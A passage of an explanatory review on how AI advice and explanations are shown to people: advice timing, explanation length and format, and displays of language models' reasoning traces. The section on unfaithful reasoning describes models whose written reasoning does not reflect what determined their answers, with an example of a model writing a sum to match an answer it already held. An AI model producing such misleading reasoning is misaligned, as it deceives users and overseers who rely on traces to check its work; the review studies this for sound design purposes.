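At 75% accuracy, this is a gain of 1 point, but at 92.5%, the accuracy of the face-recognition model, it is a loss of about 3 points. The two effects cancel out at about 79% accuracy. In practice, the effects would vary by AI and task, but the calculation shows why a design that helps people supervise a weak system can make them perform worse with a strong one.

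The first reason to delay AI advice is anchoring, people's tendency to stay close to the first answer they see. Someone who has already seen the AI's answer can no longer judge the case independently. Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. They gave reasoning problems to 1,372 people and varied whether the AI's answers were correct. *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to "cognitive surrender," study finds* (Dolan, 2026) reports that AI made people more accurate when it was right and considerably less accurate when it was wrong. An organisation that employs people to catch an AI's errors needs judgements that the AI hasn't already shaped.

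The severity of a mistake also matters, but the calculation above counts every wrong answer as equally bad. At a border, accepting a false passport may be far worse than checking a genuine one twice. Kokje and colleagues therefore consider delayed advice more useful in passport control and healthcare, and immediate advice more useful where the risk is low and time is short.

But answering first makes users more likely to keep their wrong answers as well as their right ones. In the dropout task, people who had chosen wrongly kept their answer about half the time when the AI offered the right one. Asking for a first answer therefore makes most sense when users know something the AI doesn't, such as what a doctor has learned from examining the patient. It makes less sense for beginners whose judgement is poor.

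Designers can vary the timing from case to case. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using the strictest designs only for the small share of decisions in which they are likely to change the outcome, taking into account the AI's uncertainty and the user's willingness to think hard. The AI could then give routine advice at once and ask for the user's own answer first when it is unsure. This would save time, but it would leave people least protected against errors the AI makes with confidence. Also asking for the user's answer first in a few randomly chosen cases would catch some of these errors.

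## How much detail people want and how much they can use

Many people in the dropout task looked at the AI's suggestion and explanation for less than five seconds, which seems a good reason to keep explanations short. Users often ask for short explanations too, but "short" can mean one feature or six. People also don't always use explanations best at the length they prefer.

### Clinicians and the top few features

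*How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* (Brown, Oguss and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 39 nurses and physicians from two American university health systems to test explanations of a model that estimates a hospital patient's risk of dying or needing intensive care within 24 hours. The model uses 55 kinds of information, such as heart rate and blood tests, many measured repeatedly during the stay.

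The researchers created five patient records by altering real ones, and the model rated all five patients as high risk. For each patient, participants read a table of measurements and ranked the five features they thought mattered most. They then saw a feature attribution, a counterfactual and a rule, one at a time and in random order, and could change their ranking after each. Under one rule, a patient who met four conditions, including a heart rate above 92, would probably be rated high risk whatever their other measurements were.

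Participants rated three statements about each explanation from −2 (strong disagreement) to +2 (strong agreement). The last row of the table shows how many features changed rank.

| Average result | Feature attribution | Counterfactual | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| It increased my trust in the prediction | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| It helped me understand the model | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| I understood the explanation | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
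| Changes to the ranking | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.68 |

Attributions did significantly better than the other two on all four measures. But the differences were small, and every average rating fell between neutral and mild agreement. When participants rated each kind of explanation again at the end, the differences in trust and understanding were no longer significant.

In the final questionnaire, 30 of the 39 participants preferred an attribution with only the top few features to one with all of them. Of the 38 who answered the question about rules, 32 preferred a short list of the most important conditions to the full list. However, 18 of the 39 wanted to see several kinds of explanation together, and seven of those wanted all three: an attribution, a counterfactual and a rule. Together these may be quite a lot to read, even if the attribution and rule are short.

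These answers are good evidence against exhaustive lists. A full attribution would have covered 55 kinds of information at many points in time, which a busy nurse would hardly have time to read. The answers are weaker evidence for very short explanations, because the clinicians' favourite kind, attributions, was also the longest. The researchers added any feature that appeared in the other two explanations, so the attributions contained five to seven features (5.6 on average). The counterfactuals and rules averaged 3.8 items each.

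The study also can't show whether short explanations lead to better care. Participants saw only patients who did look high-risk, so they had no wrong ratings to catch. A change in someone's ranking shows that an explanation influenced them, but not that it improved their judgement.

### Three features or six

People asked directly whether they want more detail can answer without giving anything up. In choice-based conjoint analysis, a market research method, they instead choose between complete products that differ in several ways at once. Researchers then estimate how much each difference mattered to the choice.

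The method treats a product as a set of attributes, each with a few possible levels. An explanation's attributes might be its format, its number of features and how specific those features are. Every level has a utility, a number that shows how much it adds to or takes away from the product's appeal. The utilities of an explanation's levels add up to its total utility, U. In the usual model, the probability that someone chooses explanation A over explanation B is

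P(A) = e^U(A) ÷ (e^U(A) + e^U(B))

Equal totals give a probability of 50%. Here is an example with invented utilities for two explanations of why someone saw an advertisement:

| Attribute | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|
| Format | Feature attribution: +0.3 | Counterfactual: −0.3 |
| Number of features | Three: −0.2 | Six: +0.2 |
| Specificity | Names of websites: +0.4 | Kinds of website: −0.4 |
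| Total utility | +0.5 | −0.5 |

The formula gives A a probability of about 73%, even though people in this example prefer six features to three. If A also had six features, its total would rise to 0.9 and its probability to about 80%. Researchers work in the opposite direction, observing many choices between different combinations and finding the utilities that best account for them.

*Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms* (Ramon, Vermeire and colleagues, 2021) reports two such studies with online workers in the United States. In the first, 216 people each made six choices between explanations of a targeted advertisement and six between explanations of a refused loan. In the second, 960 people each made six such choices about a loan for either a laptop or a house, which was either granted or refused.

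People generally preferred explanations with six features to those with three. In the first study, the utilities were +0.32 for six features and −0.32 for three for explanations of an advertisement, and +0.46 and −0.46 for explanations of a refused loan. With everything else equal, the formula implies that an average respondent would choose the longer explanation about 66% of the time for the advertisement and 72% of the time for the loan. In the second study, three of the four groups had the same preference. The fourth group, who read about a refused laptop loan, had no clear preference.

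Most groups preferred moderate complexity, so Ramon and colleagues understate their result when they conclude that people "tolerate" it. This preference doesn't contradict the clinicians' answers, because the long version in these studies had only six features, which would have been a typical length for the attributions the clinicians liked.

The detail in an explanation depends on how specific its features are as well as how many it includes. People preferred general features, such as "sports websites", in explanations of advertisements, but specific ones in explanations of loans. Those who did better on a short test of careful thinking had a stronger preference for specific features in explanations of loans, but not a stronger preference for more features.

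The format people preferred depended on the decision being explained. Counterfactuals were unpopular for advertisements and granted loans, but about as popular as attributions for refused loans. This is reasonable, because someone who has just got a loan has little use for knowing what would have led to a refusal.

Respondents were choosing for somebody else. One question, for instance, was which explanation they would prefer if they were Vero, who had seen an advertisement for fashion. They also had to read both explanations to do the paid task, so choosing the longer one took little extra effort. Someone who sees dozens of advertisements a day might not want six reasons for each. The studies compared only two lengths, so they can't show at what point people begin to find an explanation too long.

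### The search for a sweet spot

In 2024, Liedeker, Düsing and colleagues looked for that point at the other end of the scale, with explanations that contained one, two or three features. In *An Empirical Investigation of Users' Assessment of XAI Explanations*, they asked 280 people to rate explanations of a credit-risk model. Each participant saw one of three kinds: a plain reason ("because X"), a counterfactual, or a more complex counterfactual with an added "even if" clause.

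The researchers measured the value of an explanation with five questions. Did the model's prediction seem accurate? Was the explanation understandable? Was it plausible? Did it have enough detail? Was it satisfying? They report two of the five in full and say that the other three followed very similar patterns:

| Number of features | Found it understandable | Found it detailed enough |
|---|---|---|
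| One | Under 75% | About 35% |
| Two | Over 80% | About 50% |
| Three | Over 80%, slightly fewer than for two | About 60% |

Liedeker and colleagues describe this as a sweet spot at medium complexity. Both ratings were lowest with one feature, which is good evidence that one is too few. The evidence for an upper limit is much weaker. Understandability fell only slightly from two features to three, and the share of people who found the explanation detailed enough was still rising at three, the largest number tested. In the Antwerp studies, three features was the short version, and people usually preferred six.

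The effect of adding features also depended on the kind of explanation. Plain reasons became easier to understand with each added feature, counterfactuals received similar ratings at every length, and "even if" explanations became harder to understand as they grew. This suggests that the limit depends more on how many relations between features a reader must keep in mind than on the number of features. Readers have to consider two hypothetical changes together to understand the sentence, whereas they can read a list of three reasons one at a time.

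The exact percentages may be unreliable. Over 80% of people found explanations with two features understandable, but when the results were split by kind and length of explanation, even the best combinations reached only about 75%. These figures can't both be right if they describe the same answers. The study also measured only opinions, and nobody had to use an explanation to predict what the model would do.

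### Four icons on a watch

Even a short paragraph may not fit on a smartwatch screen. In *Less or More*, 44 people watched 30-second videos of everyday activities and imagined they were the person wearing the camera. After each video, a simulated watch recommended an action, such as searching for a cooking video, and participants accepted or dismissed it.

Each person tried four versions of the watch. One gave no explanation, and another showed a scrollable paragraph. A third always showed four short items with icons: the user's apparent goal, activity, location and the object they were using. The fourth showed these items automatically when the system had low confidence in its recommendation, and otherwise only when the user pressed a button.

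When the short items were always visible, people decided about 2.7 seconds faster than with the paragraph and rated the mental effort of reading 0.8 points lower on a seven-point scale. But they were about half a point less satisfied with the short items as explanations, although this difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

The interviews show why it is hard to please people with a single length of explanation. Thirty-one participants said that the paragraph read like human speech and was easy to understand, while 30 complained that it had too much text, so at least 17 of the 44 participants said both. Twenty-three said that the icons in the short explanations, or the connections between them, were hard to understand. Readers of the icons have to work out for themselves how the location and the object suggest the goal, which the paragraph explains.

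People were more satisfied with the AI's recommendations when the short items were always visible than when the system decided whether to show them. Thirty participants disliked the extra effort that the fourth version required. But when people ranked all four versions, the rankings of the three with explanations did not differ significantly. The study therefore provides some evidence, though not conclusive, that people prefer explanations that are always visible. Participants had also agreed to spend an hour evaluating explanations in a laboratory, and might be less patient with explanations on a watch they wore all day.

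People also accepted a larger share of recommendations with the always-visible items than with the paragraph, by about seven percentage points. The researchers did not measure whether the extra recommendations were good ones, so it is unclear whether this was a benefit, and the system had low confidence in half of all its recommendations. They warn that people may have trusted the system more because the display was simple, not because they understood more. People rated their own understanding about equally with all three kinds of explanation.

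### Does liking an explanation mean understanding it?

Two older studies of how much information to give people measured different outcomes. In the 2016 experiment on peer grading, Kizilcec found that a large amount of information could reduce trust. *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013) found that the fullest explanations led to the best understanding.

Kulesza and colleagues gave 17 people up to eight song recommendations each, with explanations on paper. They distinguished two ways of simplifying an explanation. Leaving out part of the truth makes it less complete, while replacing the real reasoning with something simpler makes it less sound. For example, the recommender combined the results of 100 decision trees, but the least sound explanation described its choice as if it depended on a single feature of the song.

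The researchers scored what each person said about how the recommender worked, counting correct statements and subtracting incorrect ones. People with the fullest explanation got three of the four highest scores, and most of those with the medium version were near the bottom. The researchers had expected the fullest version to overwhelm people and the medium version to work best. People found very unsound explanations more mentally demanding and lost trust in them.

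The study was small, with only four or five people per version. A researcher also asked participants after every song why they thought the system had chosen it, which gave them a strong reason to read the explanations. The result shows that people can use a lot of detail when they have time and a reason to study it, but not that someone listening to music at home would try to.

A larger experiment kept the information the same and changed only its format. Tambwekar and Gombolay (2024), in *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems*, asked 231 people to predict what a simulated self-driving car would do next on a motorway. Each participant saw the car's rules in only one format, which was either a decision tree (a chart of yes-or-no questions), text, simplified text with indentation, or program code.

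Participants answered four prediction questions before seeing the explanation and four with its help, and rated their confidence in each answer from 0.2 to 1. The researchers calculated how much each person improved:

score = sum of (c × d) with the explanation − sum of (c × d) before it

Here c is the person's confidence, and d is +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. Someone who is wrong on one question with a confidence of 0.6 and then right with a confidence of 0.8 gains 0.8 − (−0.6) = 1.4 points. The score therefore rewards people for being confident only when they are right.

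People predicted the car's behaviour best with the tree. The researchers estimate from their model that people with the tree got 1.1 to 1.3 more of the four questions right than people with either kind of text, and scored about 2.5 points higher than people with the simplified text. But people rated the simplified text as significantly more useful than the tree. They rated the tree about as easy to use as the simplified text, and trust did not differ between the formats.

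All four formats contained the same rules, so the number of facts can't explain this result. A likely reason is that the tree reduced how much people had to read for each question. It had three levels, with up to seven yes-or-no questions, but a reader following one path had to answer only three. A reader of the text had to find the relevant sentences first. People may have judged the text by how familiar it looked rather than by how quickly they could find an answer in it.

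How details appear may also matter. *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?* (2026) describes an experiment in which 32 people read about the data behind a tool that recommended homes, then wrote a critique of it. Each person read either a summary or a detailed account, shown either all at once or in steps. People felt more comfortable with the summaries, but those who saw the details in steps wrote the best critiques and reported about as much mental effort as those who read a summary. When all the details appeared at once, the critiques were not consistently better than those based on a summary. Each group had only about eight people, so showing details in steps is a promising idea for designers but not yet an established result.

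### Easy explanations and confident misreadings

An explanation can be easy to understand and still lead people to a wrong conclusion. For example, a bar chart may correctly show that a patient's weight is important to a medical model. A reader may then assume that gaining weight would raise the predicted risk, although the chart shows only how much weight matters, not in which direction.

In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues tested how often people make such mistakes. They showed 200 people in the United Kingdom four explanations of models that predicted the risk of a chronic disease. The explanations were a bar chart of how much each measurement counted overall, a map of how the prediction changed as two measurements varied, a counterfactual, and the whole model, shown as an equation or a decision tree.

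For each explanation, participants judged whether two statements were true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation showed whether one statement was true or false. The other went beyond the explanation, so the correct response was "impossible to infer".

| Explanation | Correct when the explanation gave the answer | Correct when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Map of two measurements | 85% | Significantly below 39% |
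| Bar chart | 68% | Significantly below 39% |
| Counterfactual | 53% | 39% |
| Whole model | 50% | Significantly below 39% |

Random guessing among the three responses would have been right a third of the time, so even the best result in the last column is poor. People usually drew a conclusion that the explanation didn't support.

People who made this mistake were often confident. For the bar chart and the whole model, they were significantly more confident than those who recognised that they couldn't tell. When the explanation did contain the answer, people who were right were more confident than those who were wrong.

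Xuan and colleagues found that people misread the bar chart and the map, the explanations they found easiest, more often than the counterfactual. But people found the whole model hard, and in the main analysis they did not misread it significantly less often than the bar chart or the map. Making an explanation harder therefore does not reliably prevent misreading. These results support a narrower claim than the researchers' conclusion that easier explanations are more misleading. The statements also differed between explanations, so some of the unsupported conclusions may have been more tempting than others.

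A short explanation may need to state its own limits. For example, a bank that lists the two features that counted most against an applicant could add that other features also played a part. Xuan and colleagues suggest stating such limits or combining explanations that complement each other. Either would make the explanation longer, but a sentence that prevents a common mistake is probably worth reading. Preventing mistakes is also a better reason than a liking for detail to want several kinds of explanation, as the clinicians did.

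### How the task, the stakes and expertise change the answer

Comparing the lengths directly resolves some of the disagreement. One feature seems too few, people often like six, and about three-quarters of the clinicians preferred the top few features to a full list. But how much detail people want also depends on how they will use the explanation.

Ahn, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, gave each of 698 people one of six scenarios, such as a refused loan, a medical diagnosis, a late arrival at a meeting or a film recommendation. Participants ranked six explanations of the outcome: a complete one that listed every cause, a counterfactual, and four comparisons with either another person or the user's own past.

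Overall, people ranked the complete explanation highest for detail, understandability, usefulness and trust, and liked it best. They found it harder to pick out the important information in it than in most of the shorter explanations, but felt it helped them most to understand the decision. Similarly, in the augmented-reality survey, 48.3% of respondents thought detailed explanations would be useful.

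The refused loan was the exception. In that case, people most liked the counterfactual, in which the applicant would have received the loan if she had a job with an income above $40,000, and a comparison with a customer who had been approved. The applicant could learn from either one what had to change. The complete explanation also included her good credit history, her bank balance, and the fact that she was single and a woman. She could do little with most of this, and some participants objected to any mention of personal characteristics.

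High stakes therefore don't always make people want more detail. A refused loan and a warning of heart trouble are both serious, but people ranked the complete explanation among the best for the warning and not for the loan. This may be because applicants already have an idea of what matters to a bank. Many participants said confidently that income or employment decided the loan, but few felt able to say which medical measurements were important. People may want to see all the causes unless they already know the likely ones, in which case the decisive one may be enough.

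The time available also matters. In the scenario about arriving late, a comparison with the usual journey did about as well as the complete explanation. The comparison was between that day's heavy snow and the usual good traffic without snow. A driver can absorb that at once, just as the watch users could decide faster with four short items than with a paragraph.

Expertise affects both what people like and what they can use, but more expertise does not always mean that more detail is better. In the study by Ahn and colleagues, people with more education found the complete explanation more understandable. In the study by Xuan and colleagues, they made fewer mistakes about what an explanation showed. In the driving experiment, the advantage of the tree and the code over text grew with computing experience. Only 46 of the 231 participants had any such experience, so this result is less certain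 than the overall advantage of the tree.

Even experts in the same hospital may need different explanations. In a study by Brown and colleagues, physicians considered explanations more important after seeing them, while nurses' opinions did not change. The researchers suggest that physicians use explanations to think through a diagnosis or treatment, whereas nurses more often follow set procedures and want information they can act on. The study didn't test this, but it would explain why a list of causes can help physicians but only delay nurses.

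The applicant and the loan officer in the bank example would differ in the same ways. The applicant mostly needs the counterfactual. An officer who has to catch the model's mistakes needs the full list, because a wrong income figure could be anywhere in it. The officer could read the list more quickly if the details appeared in steps. Each of them could be allowed to set the level of detail, but this relies on people choosing what helps them. The people who rated simplified text as more useful than the tree might well have chosen the text, and then predicted the car's behaviour less accurately.

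## How people want to see a language model's reasoning

Many language models now write out their working, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. A trace can be far longer than any explanation in the experiments described so far. *ReTrace* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) cites a small model that averaged more than 15,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per mathematics question. Companies therefore have to decide how much of the trace to show and in what form.

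### One wrong answer, five displays

Suppose a museum charges €12 for a ticket, or €6 for children under 12. A user asks a language model what two adults with children aged 8 and 12 would pay. The right answer is €42, because a 12-year-old pays full price, but the model answers €36.

| Display | What the user sees besides the answer |
|---|---|
| Nothing | |
| Raw trace | Two adults, so 24. Two children. Under 12 pays 6. One is 8, fine. The other is 12, hmm, is that under 12? They say "children", so probably both count. 6 + 6 = 12. Wait, check the adults. 2 × 12 = 24, yes. 24 + 12 = 36. |
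| Summary of the trace | Worked out the adult and child tickets, then checked the total. |
| Collapsible panel | "Thought for 5 seconds". A click opens the trace or its summary. |
| Explanation written afterwards | Two adult tickets cost €24 and two child tickets cost €12, so the family pays €36. |

The explanation written afterwards is the easiest to read, but only the raw trace contains the doubt about the 12-year-old. The collapsible panel is an on-demand explanation, so it helps only people who open it.

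*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what seem to be summaries instead of the raw reasoning traces. DeepSeek shows the full trace of its R1 model, so several of the studies below use R1.

### Turning the trace into a tree

Pang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Reasoning*, built a program called Hippo that lets people review and edit a trace from R1 before they see the answer. It works in four steps:

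1. A second language model splits the trace into topics and subtopics, which appear one by one as a tree. For a question about where to spend a spring holiday, one branch might cover beaches, with quieter beaches below it.
2. The second model marks places where the user could supply something missing, such as a budget. Hippo pauses there and puts the question to the user, leaving out questions that nearly repeat earlier ones.
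3. The user answers or skips the question, and can also add, rewrite, delete or regenerate parts of the tree.
4. R1 writes its answer from the edited trace. When the user points at a sentence in the answer, Hippo highlights related parts of the tree. The match depends on similar meaning, so it doesn't prove that one passage led to the other.

The study had 16 participants aged 19 to 40, including students and people who worked in medicine, finance and film. All used chatbots more than once a week. They asked for advice on two dilemmas, such as whether to confront a friend who keeps eating their food. They used Hippo for one dilemma and a plain-text trace, which they could also edit, for the other.

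| Rating (1–7) | Editable text | Hippo |
|---|---|---|
| Control over the reasoning steps | 4.19 | 5.75 |
| Making sense of the topics | 5.19 | 6.44 |
| Layout made the logic easy to understand | 3.44 | 6.00 |
| Awareness of the model's assumptions | 4.69 | 6.25 |
| Confidence in their own decision | 5.06 | 6.06 |
| Satisfaction with the answer | 5.50 | 6.06 |
| Would use it for important decisions | 4.00 | 5.25 |

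The first five differences were statistically significant, though confidence only just reached the threshold. The last two were not.

Hippo gave people a greater sense of control than plain text did, and much of that probably came from being shown where their input mattered. The ability to edit can't explain the difference, because people could edit the trace in both versions. One participant said of the plain text, "I know that I can edit, but I don't know where to start". With Hippo, everyone responded to the questions, but people rarely changed the tree unprompted.

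All 16 participants valued seeing the reasoning, but 11 said they rarely or never looked at traces when they normally used chatbots. Pang and colleagues found that the length of the plain text kept people from engaging with it. One participant skimmed it in under a minute because it took so much effort to follow. The tree partly solved this problem, but it took people more time, and one participant thought a model that needed so much confirmation couldn't be very good.

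The dilemmas had no correct answers, so the study can't show whether Hippo led to better decisions. Seven participants read the model's answer more cautiously after using Hippo and seven read it less cautiously, including one who trusted it to match the feedback they had given.

### How hard raw traces are to read

In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) showed 100 people five questions about the timing of events, with the answers and some reasoning. Each group of 25 saw either a raw R1 trace or one of three shorter texts: a summary of under 100 words, an explanation written afterwards, or a correct chain of reasoning that an ordinary program had built from the relevant facts.

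| Average rating | Raw trace | Summary | Explanation written afterwards | Program's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I could follow each step (1–5) | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |
| Mental demand (lower is easier) | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |
| Frustration (lower is better) | 4.58 | 2.04 | 2.42 | 2.42 |

The raw trace did worst on all three. Its differences from the program's reasoning were significant, and Bhambri and colleagues report no other significance tests. A summary seems to remove most of the burden, but people only rated these texts and didn't have to find anything in them.

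ReTrace, the program built by Felder and colleagues, keeps the whole reasoning trace but adds an outline. A language model sorts the text into phases: defining the problem, finding a first solution, checking it and giving the final answer. It then briefly summarizes each phase, and users can click through to the original text. One version of the display shows the phases as blocks that fill the screen, and the other shows them as a timeline.

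To compare both versions with the raw text, the researchers had 18 people each use all three displays. The traces came from an arithmetic problem, a question about a history passage and a logic puzzle. Checking made up 65% of the steps in the arithmetic trace and 88% in the history trace, so readers of the raw text had to get through a lot of repetition.

| Median result | Raw text | Blocks | Timeline |
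|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the participant's summary of the model's strategy (0–2) | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Ease of the task (1–7) | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Workload (lower is better) | 20.5 | 12.5 | 15.0 |
| Judged the model's answer correctly (number of people) | 17 of 18 | 17 of 18 | 16 of 18 |

The timeline was significantly easier than the raw text, and the blocks significantly reduced workload. Eleven people liked the blocks best, six the timeline and one the raw text, which one participant compared to "a book without chapters". But neither display saved significant time, perhaps because people spent time exploring it.

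People using the blocks were much better at estimating how much of the trace consisted of checking, but the blocks came with a chart showing exactly that. It matters more whether an outline helps people spot a wrong answer, but these problems were too easy to test that, since nearly everyone judged the answers correctly with the raw text.

### Six formats and their errors

In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) prompted GPT-5 to solve arithmetic, factual and logic problems in six formats. The solutions had about four steps each and were much shorter and tidier than raw traces. The researchers kept only the problems that GPT-5 had solved correctly in all six formats, then inserted one mistake, such as a wrong sum, into some of the solutions.

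The 50 participants came from university classes. Each saw one problem in all six formats, some of which contained an error, and marked the faulty step or said there was none. They rated the formats on another problem and chose a favourite at the end.

| Format | Overall favourite | Found the planted error | Saw an error in a correct solution | Would rely on it (1–5) | Easy to understand (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
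| Direct answer | 6% | 60.0% | 12.5% | 3.32 | 3.66 |
| Step by step | 22% | 95.5% | 7.7% | 4.04 | 4.12 |
| Majority of several attempts | 0% | 73.2% | 12.5% | 3.37 | 3.61 |
| Plan, then solution | 26% | 57.1% | 19.2% | 3.88 | 3.62 |
| Series of smaller problems | 22% | 90.5% | 20.8% | 3.52 | 3.28 |
| General template, then solution | 14% | 52.2% | 17.4% | 3.54 | 3.08 |

Plain step-by-step reasoning gave the best results for finding errors, avoiding false alarms, reliance and ease. The most popular format, a plan followed by a solution, was among the worst for finding errors. Lim and colleagues conclude that people's preferences differ sharply from what helps them check the reasoning.

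The evidence for this is mixed. The difference between 26% and 22% is only two people. Step-by-step reasoning got the most votes for making errors easiest to detect, and the series of smaller problems got the most for locating them. Participants found the most errors in these two formats, so they had a fairly good idea of what helped them.

The false-alarm rates are also uncertain because each person made at most one such judgement per format. The lowest and highest rates seem to be 2 in 26 and 5 in 24. The gap in finding errors is much larger and harder to explain by chance. Apparently 21 of 22 people found the error in the step-by-step reasoning, compared with 12 of 21 in the plan. But everyone saw the same problem six times, so a correct version could have revealed the mistake in another.

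In *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Schröppel (2026) found a clearer gap between ratings and performance. Eighty people checked a model's solutions to four mathematics problems, and two of the solutions were wrong. One group read ordinary step-by-step text. The other read self-contained steps with clickable links between them, a format that made the solutions about three times as long.

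People rated the structured version as easier to use than the ordinary text (6.09 against 5.69 out of 7) and more useful (5.83 against 5.43). But they were no better at judging whether the answers were correct. They were right 62% of the time with the structured version and 68% with the ordinary text, and the difference was not significant. The published figures also imply that 24 of 37 people with the structured version missed both wrong answers, compared with 19 of 43 with the ordinary text. That difference could also be due to chance, but it is no evidence that the extra structure helped.

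### Reasoning that may not be the real reasoning

A more basic objection to all these displays is that a model writes a trace to reach an answer, not to inform a reader. Training can favour a trace that leads to good answers even if it is confusing or partly wrong.

Bhambri and colleagues found evidence for this by training four small models on the texts they had shown to people. Three of the four became most accurate when trained on R1's raw traces, which people found hardest to read. The program's reasoning, which people found easiest to follow, was among the worst training material. *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025), a companion study by the same researchers, found that small models trained on correct traces often wrote a correct trace and then gave a wrong answer. A correct trace therefore doesn't guarantee a correct answer, though larger models may make this mistake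 less often.

A trace may also be unfaithful, meaning it doesn't show how the model reached its answer. Lim and colleagues cite work by Turpin and colleagues (2023) in which models' written reasoning did not reflect the factors that determined their answers. Pang and colleagues cite a similar finding for newer reasoning models. In the museum example, the model might have reached €36 because the question resembled others about families with two children, then written a sum to match, and the text would look the same as if the sum had produced the answer.

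If so, making a trace clearer could lead people to trust it more than they should. Palod and colleagues tested this with 125 high-school graduates, who judged R1's answers to problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The problems were too hard for most of them to solve, and half of the answers were wrong. Participants earned a bonus for each correct judgement. They saw the answer alone or with one of four additions: R1's full trace, a summary of it, an explanation arguing that the answer was right, or arguments for and against the answer.

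People said that the explanation arguing for R1's answer helped them understand how the AI had reached it in 83% of cases, compared with 56.5% for R1's own trace. But a different model wrote that explanation, so it could not show how R1 had reached the answer, and people were apparently judging how well the text read.

People who found a trace helpful accepted 86.7% of the answers, although only half of all the answers were correct. Those who found it unhelpful accepted 35.6% and judged correctly more often (66.7% of the time, against 55.8%). This fits the objection, but it doesn't prove that helpful-looking traces misled people, because they may have called a trace helpful after they had already accepted the answer.

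### Whether readers check the steps

The usual reply is that a trace can be worth checking even if it isn't faithful to how the model reached its answer. A step that treats a 12-year-old as under 12 is wrong, however the model arrived at €36. But checking the trace protects users only if they notice such errors.

People often find errors in a language model's reasoning when the problem is easy and they know to look for them. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) gave each of 125 students ten solutions to school-level mathematics problems. One group read plain text. The others used an interactive version with highlighted steps, lines of simple program code, or a diagram with arrows between the steps.

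| Format | Judged the solution correctly | Identified the wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% |
| Interactive steps | 80.6% | 79.3% |
| Program code | 82.5% | 80.1% |
| Diagram | 85.6% | 85.2% |

Students did significantly better on both measures with all three interactive formats than with plain text. But nine of every ten solutions contained an error, so a student who called every solution wrong would have scored 90% in the first column, more than any group. The second column is better evidence because students had to find the faulty step. Those results support interactive formats more strongly than Schröppel's do, possibly because Schröppel's version made the text much longer, while these formats added colours, a summary of the problem and buttons for moving through the steps.

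People find fewer errors when the reasoning has no arithmetic to check. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), Park, Deng and colleagues showed 800 people one case each: a picture, a short description of a social situation and a model's reasoning about whether someone had behaved acceptably. Participants had to say whether the reasoning contained an error.

| Reasoning | Said it contained an error |
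|---|---|
| No planted error | 15.5% |
| Missing step | 39.4% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% |

About 60% of participants didn't notice missing steps, even though the researchers had asked them directly about errors. Gaps are harder to find than contradictions because readers have to think of what should be there. Some participants may also have thought a missing step was too obvious to need stating. Missing steps were the most common kind of error in the researchers' analysis of six models, so people may be worst at finding the errors they encounter most often.

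Confident wording made errors harder to catch. People reported an error in 40.5% of cases when the reasoning used words such as "definitely", compared with 50.4% when it used words such as "might", but their trust in the model barely differed between the two wordings. People who missed an error rated their trust at 3.12 out of 7, close to the 3.23 given by people who had read flawless reasoning, while those who noticed the error rated it at 1.99.

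The exam problems used by Palod and colleagues are a harder test, because most participants couldn't check the steps by solving the problem themselves:

| What people saw with the answer | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Explanation arguing for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
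| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

In Palod and colleagues' study, seeing the full trace made people accept more correct answers without changing their acceptance of wrong ones, so their judgements improved from 53.8% correct to 60.4%. This result is more favourable to traces than the paper's conclusion that they persuade people whether or not the answer is right. People shown the arguments for and against also judged 60.4% correctly, and they accepted fewer wrong answers. However, each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so a difference of seven points could easily be chance.

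These figures only partly support the reply. The trace didn't increase people's trust in wrong answers, but it didn't help people reject them either, and catching wrong answers is the main reason to check the steps. People accepted more than half of the wrong answers even when they could see the whole trace and had money at stake, and in everyday use many would not have opened it.

Software could do some of the checking. In the study by Park and colleagues, language models were also worse at detecting missing steps than other errors. With a general instruction to look for errors, they caught 31% of the missing steps. Describing the possible kinds of error raised this to 79% without more false alarms. An instruction aimed at missing steps raised it to 90%, but the models then wrongly flagged half of the sound reasoning.

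A display could turn such a warning into a question for the user, much as Hippo does with a holiday budget. The question "Does the 12-year-old count as under 12?" is quicker to read than the trace and points to the step that decides the price. Pang and colleagues found that people answer questions like this, but didn't test whether the questions help people catch a wrong answer.

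## Whether people want to control the explanation, and whether control helps

People who used Hippo felt more in control of a model's reasoning, although they rarely edited it unless the program prompted them with a question. Interviewees often say they also want control over explanations, but few experiments have tested whether it helps them, and the results so far are less encouraging than the interviews.

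### What people ask for

*Notion of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Haque, Islam and Mikalef, 2023) reports on five focus groups with 30 people aged 19 to 35, most of them students. The groups discussed examples of recommended products, homes and films. Participants wanted to choose whether to see an explanation and how much information it contained, and to be able to ask for more. One said, "I should be able to decide how much information is provided to me."

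They worried about being overwhelmed but also wanted all the necessary information about anything they might buy. Asking for control is an easy way to express both concerns. The facilitator also asked what they would do if a company gave them too little information, which invites people to say they would request more.

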